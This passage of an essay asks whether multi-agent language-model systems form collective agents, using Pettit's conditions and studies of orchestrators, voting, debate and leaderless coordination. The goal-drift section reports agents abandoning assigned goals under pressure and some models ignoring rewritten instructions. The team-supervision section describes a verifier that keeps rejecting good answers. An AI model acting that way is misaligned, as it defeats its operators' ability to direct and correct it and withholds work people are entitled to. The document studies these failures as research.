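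A group can also fail the test even if it is an agent, because the simple model has to assume what form the group's utility takes. If a country cared only about staying below some limit, the formula above would fit it badly. The researchers also had to assume that interventions change a country's $A/B$ but not its $D/B$, since both can't be determined from a single observed level of pollution. They can prove that this assumption holds for VCG, but not for the other rules. And when a neural network learns $\omega$, a bad fit may only mean that the network needed more data or better training.

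A good fit can be misleading too. For *any* levels of pollution, there are utilities that make those levels an equilibrium. One only has to set

$$\frac{A_c}{B_c} = 2\left(q_c + \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q\right).$$

Suppose the two countries from the example each produce one unit, simply because an old treaty tells them to. With $A/B = 4$ in both countries, the simple model reproduces this perfectly. In the simulation, the network could use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set the $A/B$ of every country, so a flexible enough network could have matched any predictable rule for setting pollution, whether or not the countries were agents. The low error for median voting is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. (There is a separate reason to expect the single-agent model to do well there. As long as the same citizen stays in the middle, the country acts on that citizen's utility.)

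A harder test would be to let each country's $A/B$ depend only on its own citizens, and then see whether the model predicts how the country reacts to changes abroad. The treaty countries would fail, because they wouldn't react at all.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the same problem in research on what neural networks compute internally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They prove that if the translation between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They even matched randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, with 100% accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction tells us little unless the translation is restricted. Their result is about single networks, but the same conclusion seems to apply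 to groups. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave $\omega$ almost unrestricted in their definition, and say any further limits should come from the application.

They discuss groups of language models only as a possible application, so there is no result yet for the systems that worry people most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that group agency may easily emerge as AI agents specialise and have to coordinate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "emergent collective agency" among the risks of open environments in which many agents interact. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests groups of language models, but with measures from information theory instead of a causal model of this kind.

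A developer could try a small version of the causal test on the patch system. Suppose she tells the agents that releasing an unsafe patch is $K$ times as bad as withholding a safe one. A single agent that minimised expected loss would release a patch only if its probability of being unsafe was below $1/(1+K)$. This threshold is 10% when $K$ is 9, and 5% when $K$ is 19. So if the system releases a patch with an 8% risk according to its own tests when $K$ is 9, it should withhold the same patch when $K$ is 19.

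She should settle on her translation before testing it on new cases, including some where she tells only one agent about the cost. If the system's verdicts shift as the formula predicts, she has some evidence of a common goal. If they don't shift at all, A, B and C may just be applying a fixed rule.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He compares this to strategy before game theory, when generals, gamblers and diplomats all knew something about conflict and cooperation, but few people would have guessed that one piece of mathematics could cover them all. Like Dennett, he asks whether it is useful to treat something as an agent, and he is interested in systems where this is useful at two levels at once.

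He wants such a theory to meet three requirements. It should use the same type of object at every level, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract". It should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. And its objects should represent something like goals and beliefs.

The causal framework does well on the single-type requirement because it models a collective agent in the same way as its members, as a variable with a decision rule and a utility function. A collective agent could therefore, in principle, be a member of a larger one. The framework represents goals explicitly as utilities, but beliefs are only implicit in how an agent responds.

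The causal framework does less well on conflicts between levels. Kulveit wants to describe a corporation that tries to make its employees more loyal, or a group that gains agency at its members' expense. In the causal framework, the corporation and its employees appear in two separate models of the same events. The corporation's model replaces the employees with a single agent, so that agent can't want anything from them. Describing the conflict would require a third model containing both, and it isn't obvious how to build one without counting the same actions twice.

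Kulveit also hopes for a theory of when a whole is kind to its parts. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) come closer to one. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the idea that an agent gives high probability to what it aims to bring about. They combine several agents into one by raising each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplying these together, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The combination is also a probability distribution, so it is the same type of object as its parts. A part benefits if its favoured outcomes become more likely under the whole, as measured by the expected logarithm of the part's own probabilities.

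Two agents with different views provably can't both benefit from combining their probabilities if there are only two possible outcomes, because the combined probability always falls between theirs. If they favour different outcomes, each would have done better alone. If they favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses out.

With three or more outcomes, every agent can benefit. Suppose two agents each give 0.90 to testing a patch further. One gives 0.07 to releasing it now and 0.03 to scrapping it, and the other reverses those two values. With equal weights, the combination gives about 0.908 to further testing and 0.046 to each alternative. Each agent's expected score rises slightly, from −0.386 to −0.381, because the combination gives a little more to further testing, which both agents want most.

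If the agents instead take a weighted average of their probabilities, none of them can gain without another losing. Lee and colleagues explain that averaging amounts to choosing a dictator at random, and an agent can lose a great deal if the dictator has opposite preferences.

Unlike the causal test, this theory is about whether the parts benefit from belonging to the whole. It also mainly describes tendencies inside one neural network at a single moment, not separate agents that exchange messages. Pettit would not make mutual benefit a condition of group agency, since an exploited worker can be a member of a company. But an agent's parts may have more reason to hold it together if they all benefit, so the theory might eventually help explain why some groups last and others fall apart.

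## AI systems with a leader, a vote or a debate

Even without results from the causal test, there is evidence on whether groups of language models can keep to a goal. Three designs are common: an orchestrator writes a plan and assigns the work, a program pools the answers of agents that work separately, or agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Applying Pettit's conditions to any of these designs again extends his account, and it requires finding out where the system stores its goals and beliefs and whether they survive when its parts change.

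### A leader with a plan

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web and a user's own files. A lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window, because the software cuts off any context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts several subagents and tells each one what to find out, which tools and sources to use, where its task ends and how to format its answer. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to do more research. If it does, it can change its strategy or start more subagents.

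The system therefore forms its goal when the lead agent interprets the question. It stores the goal in the plan and revises it as results come in. The subagents' work depends heavily on how precisely the lead agent passes the goal on. In an early version, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each interpreted its task reasonably, but together they left gaps and repeated each other's work.

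Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. This is weak evidence that the group is an agent in addition to its members. On a different test, Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may come from reading more, just as a historian with ten research assistants gets through more documents than she could alone.

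Pettit describes a group under a dictator as one empowered individual, and the research system fits that description fairly well. The lead agent sets every task, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other and report their findings back to the lead agent. On this reading, the system's goals are the lead agent's goals, so an investigator could learn what the system will pursue by studying that one agent.

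However, a dictator also holds an office, and a treaty that a king signs for the crown binds his successor even though the king's private ambitions die with him. We can ask what would happen to a goal if the workers, the orchestrator or the plan were replaced or lost, to find out whether it belongs to the lead agent or to the organisation it leads.

### Replacing the workers

Replacing the workers should matter least. In the research system, the lead agent can start new workers for every round of searching, and the goal is stored outside them.

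*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides some evidence that direction can come from outside the workers. Shen, Gong and colleagues built a supervisor that watches another agent answer questions and intervenes when it strays from the task, for example when it keeps searching for facts about a film after finding the actress it needed. They trained the supervisor with one worker model and then paired it with three others. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the workers' answers matched the correct ones.

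| Worker model | Alone | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 35.4 | 41.3 |

The gap between the best and worst worker shrank from about 15 points to about 10. We would expect this if the supervisor supplied some of the direction that the workers had supplied before. But the scores measure how well the workers did, not what they were trying to do, and any help that benefits weak workers most would also narrow the gap.

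### Replacing the orchestrator

Replacing the orchestrator changes the system more, because the orchestrator makes the decisions and reads all the reports. The best evidence comes from experiments on goal drift in single agents, so it applies to orchestrators only indirectly.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of its portfolio. Some stocks served this goal and others served a rival goal, such as profit. News stories and emails pressured the agent to pursue the rival goal, but never told it to switch. The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks serving its assigned goal without pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

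When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. More emphatic instructions, which told the agent to ignore the rival goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every model.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the rival goal as a means to its real one, then switch back. For instance, it might build up the fund's assets before using them to lower emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested its new money correctly in all 240 of these runs, some of them after a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

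An agent under pressure can keep to its goal just by repeating what it did before, so a low drift score may only reflect repetition. Switching back is a better test of purposive flexibility, because the agent has to change its behaviour to pursue its goal. To find out why agents failed to switch back, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced it with meaningless replies that appeared to come from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate patterns of earlier behaviour in their context. They call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

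Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations in the other models.

They then changed who was in charge. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted, and another model took over with the whole record in its context and the original goal still in its instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually recognised the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. (A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.)

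The fund's goal after a change of personnel depended on which model took over. Given the same record of the predecessor's drift, GPT-5.1 returned to making a profit and Qwen3-235B did not, so in the notation used earlier, $A(c, m)$ differed from $A(c, m')$. The two models resolved the conflict between the instructions and the record of past behaviour differently. A successor that continues the drift therefore does not show that the fund passes Pettit's test, even though the fund pursues the same goal before and after the change.

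A model can also follow the record when it should follow new instructions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its instructions to make the goal low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If such a model led the patch system, a developer might rewrite the charter without changing the system's behavior.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no general criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as setting new priorities after receiving new intelligence. Pettit's account suggests that a change of goal looks like adaptation if any properly instructed orchestrator would have made it given the same evidence, and like drift if only this one would have. This criterion is incomplete because all the available models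 might misread the evidence in the same way.

### Losing the plan

If the plan file disappears, the orchestrator stays the same but loses what it had decided. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested something close to this with an agent that plays exploratory computer games. In some runs, the agent lacked the store that normally held its commitments. The software still worked out which plan the full system would have adopted, but hid it from the agent. The agent departed from this hidden plan at essentially every step, whereas it never abandoned its plan when the store was in place. Removing a different aid, which kept each goal next to the objects it concerned, caused no drift.

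The software computed the hidden plan from records that the system still had, so the information wasn't lost, but the agent didn't act on it. This suggests that storing the reasons for a decision isn't enough, and that the system also has to show the decision itself to whoever acts next. A company might have the same problem if its board's minutes were complete but nobody sent the resolutions to the managers.

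This is a small result, however, from one agent in one game, with three runs in each condition. One of the three runs without the store never produced a plan to compare. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs, so we can't tell whether keeping to its plans helped. And an agent that departs from a plan may still be pursuing the same goal by another route.

If the research system lost the file containing its plan, the lead agent could plan again from the user's question. The new plan might well be different, since Anthropic says its agents can take quite different valid paths from the same starting point. That would do little harm if the file contained only a list of searches. But if it also recorded which sources the lead agent had decided not to trust, the system would lose that judgment too.

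### Supervising a team

In a team, drift can begin with a worker that puts its own role ahead of the task. Shen and colleagues describe a verifier that repeatedly rejects good answers because it gives too much weight to accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. They built a team of five agents with different roles and let a supervisor read the messages between agents. The supervisor could attach advice to a message or send it back.

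When an untrained supervisor could intervene at every handover, the team's average score fell from 42.5 to 35.3, and steps per question rose from 9.2 to 24.1. To train the supervisor, the researchers returned to saved moments in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and rewarded the ones that led to better answers than leaving the team alone. The trained supervisor raised the score to 47.8, with 11.9 steps per question.

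The gains came mostly from questions that require several linked facts. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team scored about three points lower with a supervisor than without one. Supervision is presumably most useful when a task is long enough for the team to stray from it.

### Pooling separate answers

In a voting system, several agents answer the same question separately, and a program returns the most common answer. There is no leader that could drift from its goal. The goal comes with the question, and the simplest version keeps nothing of it once the program has counted the votes.

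Pooling can still make a system's verdicts steadier. Suppose that in every run each agent judges a particular patch safe with a certain probability, independently of the others. With three agents and a probability of 0.8, the majority judges the patch safe with probability 0.896. Two separate runs of the system then agree with probability

$$0.896^2 + 0.104^2 \approx 0.81.$$

The table gives the same figure for other cases.

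| Chance that an agent says "safe" | One agent | Three agents | Eleven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 81% | 98% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% | 86% |
| 60% | 52% | 54% | 63% |

Pooling makes the group's verdict much more stable when the agents clearly lean one way, but only a little more stable when they are almost evenly divided. It stabilises wrong verdicts as much as right ones. If each of eleven agents had only a 20% chance of recognising that a safe patch is safe, the group would reach the same verdict in two runs 98% of the time, and that verdict would nearly always be wrong.

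These figures depend on the agents' errors being independent, which is unlikely if the agents run on the same model. Suppose instead that one patch in ten contains a trap that fools every agent, such as a harmful file with an innocent name. On the other patches, each agent is wrong one time in nine, independently of the other agents. Each agent is then wrong on 20% of patches, and traps cause half of those errors.

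| Number of agents | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

A developer can't tell which column applies to her system by measuring one agent's error rate. Adding agents removes only the independent errors, so with shared errors the system's error rate can never fall below 10%.

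A standard formula covers less extreme cases. If the verdicts of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, the average vote of $n$ agents varies as much as the average vote of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. When $\rho$ is 0.3, eleven agents are worth 2.75 independent ones, and a hundred agents are worth only about 3.3.

Shared errors can also make a system look more stable than it is, because all eleven agents will be misled in the same way every time. To test whether the verdict responds to evidence, the developer could point out the harmful file and check whether the agents change their answers.

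A voting system can answer each question the same way every time and still lack a coherent set of attitudes. List and Pettit's theorem implies that majority verdicts can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. A system that polls its agents afresh each time also never compares its answers. Suppose its usual answers to ten related questions are consistent with each other, and it gives the usual answer to each question 95% of the time. The chance that it gives all ten usual answers is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one answer differs from the usual one, and the system doesn't check whether it is still consistent with the rest.

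Repeated votes can undermine goals in the same way. Suppose eleven agents vote before every step on which of two faults to repair, and each favours the first with probability 0.6. The first fault wins any one vote about 75% of the time. If a repair takes five steps, the chance that all five votes go the same way is

$$0.7535^5 + 0.2465^5 \approx 0.24.$$

About three times out of four, the system would change course before finishing a repair. It would do better to vote once and keep to the result, but that requires a record of what it decided.

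### Debating until they agree

In a typical debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, then answers again, often for several rounds before a final vote. Each agent's current belief is in its context and can change with what it reads. Debate is closer to Pettit's straw vote than simple pooling is, because the members can reconsider. But it matters whether they change their answers because they have seen a good reason or only because the others disagree.

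In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. The figures below are for agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| Mathematical word problems | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Completing everyday descriptions | 79.0% | 78.7% |
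| Common sense | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Judging which reply people prefer | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Accuracy improved on only one of the seven tasks, by about one point, and fell by nine points on formal logic. Choi and colleagues model debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. To check this, they ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same point, with a mixture of Qwen and Llama agents. The agents' average accuracy stayed about the same. The steady fall on formal logic in the table is worse than expected from a martingale, so chance or a tendency to move towards wrong answers may also have contributed.

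Agents can reach agreement without learning anything. Suppose three of five agents have the right answer, and in each round every agent adopts the answer of an agent picked at random, possibly itself. The expected share of right answers stays at 60%, but all five agents will eventually agree, and there is a 40% chance that they will agree on the wrong answer. A majority vote before the debate would have given the right answer. If the agents always joined the majority instead, the debate would end with the same result as the vote but use more computation.

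Language models do seem prone to this sort of conformity. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting accounts for most of the gains from debate, that debaters tend to agree too early unless a separate agent evaluates their arguments, and that they become more confident over the rounds instead of better calibrated. In the experiments on echoing, agents also began to mirror their conversation partners.

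A developer could tell conformity from reasoning by running many debates in which only one agent has decisive evidence. For example, only A might have seen the patch corrupt saved files. If the agents weigh each other's reasons, A should convince the other two. If they copy each other at random, A's view will win one time in three, and if they follow the majority, it will never win.

### Debates about questions without agreed answers

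Giovannelli and Kent think that debate is more valuable for questions on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position, such as whether AI should have rights. In their system, each agent keeps an explicit structure of beliefs. It has a thesis, claims that support the thesis, and the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind those claims. These items have strengths between 0 and 1, and the software lowers any claim that is stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If an agent has $n$ claims with average strength $\bar{s}$, the strength of its thesis is

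$$s_\theta = \bar{s} \times \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose an agent's three claims have strengths 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Its thesis has strength $0.7 \times 3/4 = 0.525$. If another agent shows that the evidence for the first claim is weak enough to lower its strength to 0.3, the thesis falls to 0.40. A change in one belief therefore spreads to the beliefs that depend on it, much as Pettit expects of an agent's attitudes.

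The agents challenge each other's beliefs, and the defender can refute a challenge, concede it or defer its answer. An adjudicator with no position of its own scores both sides. If the challenger wins, the defender has to weaken something in its structure. No agent can strengthen its existing beliefs on its own authority.

A remaining problem is that each agent tries to maximise the strength of its thesis, which is a strange aim for a believer. Although the challenges are supposed to expose padding, the formula still gives a thesis more strength when padding is added. In the example, a fourth claim of strength 0.6 would raise the strength of the thesis from 0.525 to 0.54, even if the claim largely repeated one of the others.

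In one experiment, an empiricist agent debated the existence of free will with an agent that took a supernaturalist view. The researchers ran ten debates of five rounds in each condition, all with OpenAI's o4-mini. An adjudicator favored the empiricist when it judged by logic alone or by logic and a duty-based ethics together, but it favored the supernaturalist when it judged by the ethics alone, even though the arguments were similar. In another experiment, adding a third agent with a different philosophy made all the agents' final beliefs vary less from debate to debate.

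The adjudicator's standards thus influenced the outcome more than anything the debaters said. If the charter fixes these standards, they are part of the organisation, and the system's conclusions can be stable. If each adjudicator instead applies its own standards, the conclusions will change with the adjudicator, and the debate begins to resemble a system with a leader.

Each agent also ends the debates with its own structure of beliefs, and there is no procedure for combining them. Every agent could be coherent without the council as a whole believing anything. If a developer turned the agents' claims into group verdicts by majority vote, the discursive dilemma could return. Giovannelli and Kent don't test whether debate brings the agents closer to the truth, which would be very hard to measure for questions like these.

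### A design with a consistency check

One could try to combine the useful parts of these systems. A version of the patch system might work as follows:

1. The developer keeps the charter, a log of test results and a record of the group's commitments in files outside any agent's context.
2. Before an agent runs a test, it writes down what it expects to observe. A program adds a conclusion to the log only if the result matches the prediction.
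3. A, B and C read the log and vote on whether the patch fixes the fault (*p*) and whether it is safe (*q*).
4. A program compares each verdict with the existing commitments. If they conflict, it finds the smallest set of conflicting entries and returns them to the agents, together with the evidence for each.
5. If the agents can't resolve the conflict, the program marks the question as undecided and withholds the patch.
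6. Both the release tool and the agent that answers users rely on the record of commitments.
7. A commitment stays in force until new evidence affects something it depends on.
8. A new agent reads the charter first, then the record and the log, but not its predecessor's messages. The developer replaces one agent at a time and tries each newcomer on old patches before it can vote.

Suppose the group has committed itself to *q* because of a test, and C later finds that the test used last week's version of the patch. The program would reopen *q* and everything that depends on it, including the decision to release. If C had only changed its mind after rereading the same evidence, the commitment would stand. The rule therefore separates changes in circumstances from changes in personnel, as Pettit's idea of a kinematics requires.

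The fourth step is probably the hardest to build. A computer can quickly check the million or so possible combinations of twenty yes-or-no propositions, but the agents write sentences, not formulas. It isn't obvious whether "the patch is safe" conflicts with "the patch slows down older machines". La Malfa and colleagues point out that "a car is coming" could be a piece of information, a warning or a request. They recommend borrowing from older languages for software agents, which label each message by type. Such labels would help the program tell a commitment from a suggestion, but it would still need a way to determine what "safe" covers. If it uses a language model for this, the check is only as reliable as that model.

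The evidence for the different parts is very uneven.

| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Plans or commitments stored outside the context | Anthropic's research system uses a stored plan, and Arjmandi's agent abandoned its plan without a store, in one game |
| Predictions written down before a test | Arjmandi built this, but his agent completed no levels |
| Limits that tie beliefs to their evidence | Giovannelli and Kent built them, but did not test whether they make beliefs more accurate |
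| Sending work back when something goes wrong | Shen and colleagues found that it helped after training and did harm before |
| Gradual replacement | Anthropic shifts users gradually to new versions of its system, but reports no test of whether goals survive |
| Newcomers who don't read their predecessors' messages | Only proposed here, though the results of Menon and colleagues are a reason to try it |
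| A program that checks group verdicts for conflicts | Only proposed here, as an adaptation of Pettit's straw vote |

The combination is also only a proposal, and its parts could interfere with each other. A lasting record protects good decisions, but agents that imitate what they find in their context may treat an old mistake as settled. To catch this, the developer could regularly have three fresh agents judge a few patches from the log alone, without seeing the group's earlier verdicts. If they often disagreed with the record, she would know that the group's beliefs had become stable for the wrong reason.

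The system's designer also chooses how much the program enforces. The more it enforces, the less the system depends on the agents accepting the group's commitments, but the agents still have to apply those commitments in situations the designer didn't foresee.

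## AI systems without a leader

Some AI systems have no orchestrator, vote counter or adjudicator to bring the other agents' work together in one place. Their agents only exchange messages, edit shared files or respond to prices, and nothing directs the whole system. Pettit's conditions don't mention a leader, and an ant colony functions without one, so if we extend those conditions to AI, a leaderless system could in principle meet them.

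### Traces in a shared workspace

Agents can coordinate without meeting or agreeing on anything. In what biologists call *stigmergy*, one agent's action leaves a trace in the environment that prompts another agent to act and leave its own trace. Ants do this with scent trails. People do it when they cut across a lawn, because each walker flattens the grass and makes the same route easier for the next, until there is a path.

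AI agents can coordinate without a leader by sharing files. Suppose agents A, B and C have no vote and no orchestrator, only a shared folder that holds a software patch and a list of open problems. A finds that the patch corrupts saved files and adds this to the list. B later reads the entry and changes the patch. C notices that the new version has no test results and runs the tests. Each agent responds to the state of the folder without sending a message or knowing who worked on it before.

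A's entry works a little like a belief of the system while it is on the list. It represents something about the patch, affects what B and C do, and stays on the list if someone shuts A down. But the folder would need more than a list for the system to have stable attitudes.

As in the earlier design with a consistency check, the release tool and the agent that answers users would have to consult the list, and the system would need a rule for handling contradictions. Without one, if C writes "safe" while A's objection is still open, each later agent may act on whichever entry it reads. The system would also need a sensible way to drop outdated entries. Scent evaporates, which suits a trail because the food it leads to runs out, but a warning about corrupted files should stay until someone fixes the fault, however old the warning is.

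The system's goal needs similar support. Suppose B's repair fails and B leaves no note. Every later agent that opens the folder sees the same problem and may try the same repair, so the system keeps working without making progress. If agents had to record failed attempts and try something different after two failures, the folder would contain part of what Pettit calls a plan for making plans. All of this can be text in the folder and doesn't require a leader.

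### Can a market want something?

*Beyond the Sum* (2025) argues that AI agents could coordinate through markets, and gives the example of modern aircraft, which many firms build together without a central authority dictating every detail. A price works somewhat like a trace. If a large testing server breaks down, the price of time on the remaining servers rises, and agents across the market run fewer tests, even if they receive no report of the breakdown.

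Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that one might view as a collective agent although its members have different objectives. A small example makes this more plausible than it sounds. Suppose three buyers would pay at most 10, 8 and 4 for an hour of testing, and three sellers would accept at least 3, 5 and 9. At a price of 6, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. The total gain is

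$$(10 + 8) - (3 + 5) = 10,$$

and no other set of trades would give more. If a new seller arrives who would accept 2, competition pushes the price below 5, the seller who needs 5 drops out, and the total gain rises to 13. That is again the maximum. A single planner who wanted the largest total gain would have made the same change, so a model with one agent predicts this market very well.

It would still be odd to say that the market wants the largest total gain. Nothing in the market represents that quantity. If the sellers agree to charge 9, only one buyer still trades, and at least 5 of the total gain of 13 is lost. The market recovers that loss only if one of the sellers sees a profit in undercutting the others.

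The market's apparent goal also depends on who is trading. If buyers who want cartoons replace buyers who want software tests, the market's computers will be used to make cartoons instead. New employees are supposed to adopt their company's aims, whereas the market's apparent goal changes to match whatever its paying buyers want. By Pettit's standard, the market therefore has no stable goals of its own, even if the one-agent model predicts its trades well.

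### Ten agents and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl's experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives agents even less contact with each other than a market does. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many others there are.

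Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 83 and all ten reason the same way. They all guess 8, which gives 80, then all guess 9, which gives 90, and keep alternating forever. To reach 83, three agents have to guess 9 while seven guess 8, so they have to behave differently even though they all receive the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The plain groups got only the rules and some advice on how to search. In the persona groups, each agent also got a persona, such as a systematic quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The remaining groups got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

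To find out whether a group was more than ten separate guessers, Riedl used mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. Let $V_t$ be the group's error in round $t$, and let $X_{k,t}$ be how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. One of his measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

When $S$ is positive, the group's present error carries more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when we measure each one separately and add the results. For example, suppose two agents each toss a coin, and a lamp lights in the next round if the coins match. Knowing whether the coins match is enough to predict the lamp, but either coin alone gives no information about it, so the score is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ bit. Riedl uses "synergy" for information that the parts carry only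 jointly.

After a correction based on shuffled data, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. This evidence is weaker than it appears from the tiny p-values for the pooled results, because only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. A different measure, of synergy between pairs of agents, was significant in 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, but in only 18% of groups whose agents had to think about the others.

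Riedl also measured how well any three agents together predicted the group's next error. They clearly predicted it in the groups told to think about the other agents, but hardly did in the plain and persona groups. Adding a third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction, so the agents seem to have settled into a common pattern around the shared feedback. Personas made agents differ more consistently from each other, and the extra instruction increased these differences. It didn't matter which personas a group had.

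None of this significantly changed how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number. Synergy alone didn't predict success either, but groups did better when they combined it with redundancy (information that several agents share). Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups in each condition.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
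| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Thinking about the other agents may even have hurt Qwen3's performance. Its agents would notice that 8 was too low and 9 too high, fail to see that the others' guesses might have changed, and reason in circles. Riedl had to add a line to their instructions telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

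The experiment shows that a few sentences in a prompt can change how agents coordinate. It is weaker evidence of group agency, because every agent's instructions already contained the group's goal, and some told the agents to complement each other. That makes the groups more like the rescuers on the beach. Riedl also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which occurs even in very simple systems. A useful further test would be to replace four of the ten agents halfway through a game. If the newcomers took over the missing roles after reading the history of "too high" and "too low" feedback, the division of labour would not depend on those particular ten agents.

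### How a population settles on a letter

Agents that meet repeatedly can create lasting conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each encounter, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a population.

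The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of 200 agents also settled on one. In a version with two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. Once a letter is ahead, agents that choose it succeed more often, so they keep choosing it.

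Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when new agents had no preference. New Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third encounter they picked M 56.3% of the time, and populations mostly ended up with M. The imbalance came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

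Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test models for bias in groups as well as individually. This is sensible, since testing new agents individually would have missed the preference for M. But giving a single agent an invented history of two failures also reveals the preference, as their figures for individual agents show. The preference is therefore a disposition of each agent that meeting other agents brings out, rather than something only the population has.

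The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed depended on the model and the letter. It was 2% in one case (one agent in a population of 48) and 67% in another. Llama 3.1 populations gave up the weaker letter without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

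Critics have suggested that the models may only be reproducing material about such games from their training data. The researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), while granting that more work is needed. For group agency, the effects of the agents' convention matter more than where they learned to converge.

A convention like this is not yet a group belief, even though everyone follows it and it can last indefinitely. The letter M doesn't represent anything as true, so the population can't be mistaken in using it, just as a country isn't mistaken in driving on the left. No evidence could count against M, and the population changes its letter only when enough agents insist on another one.

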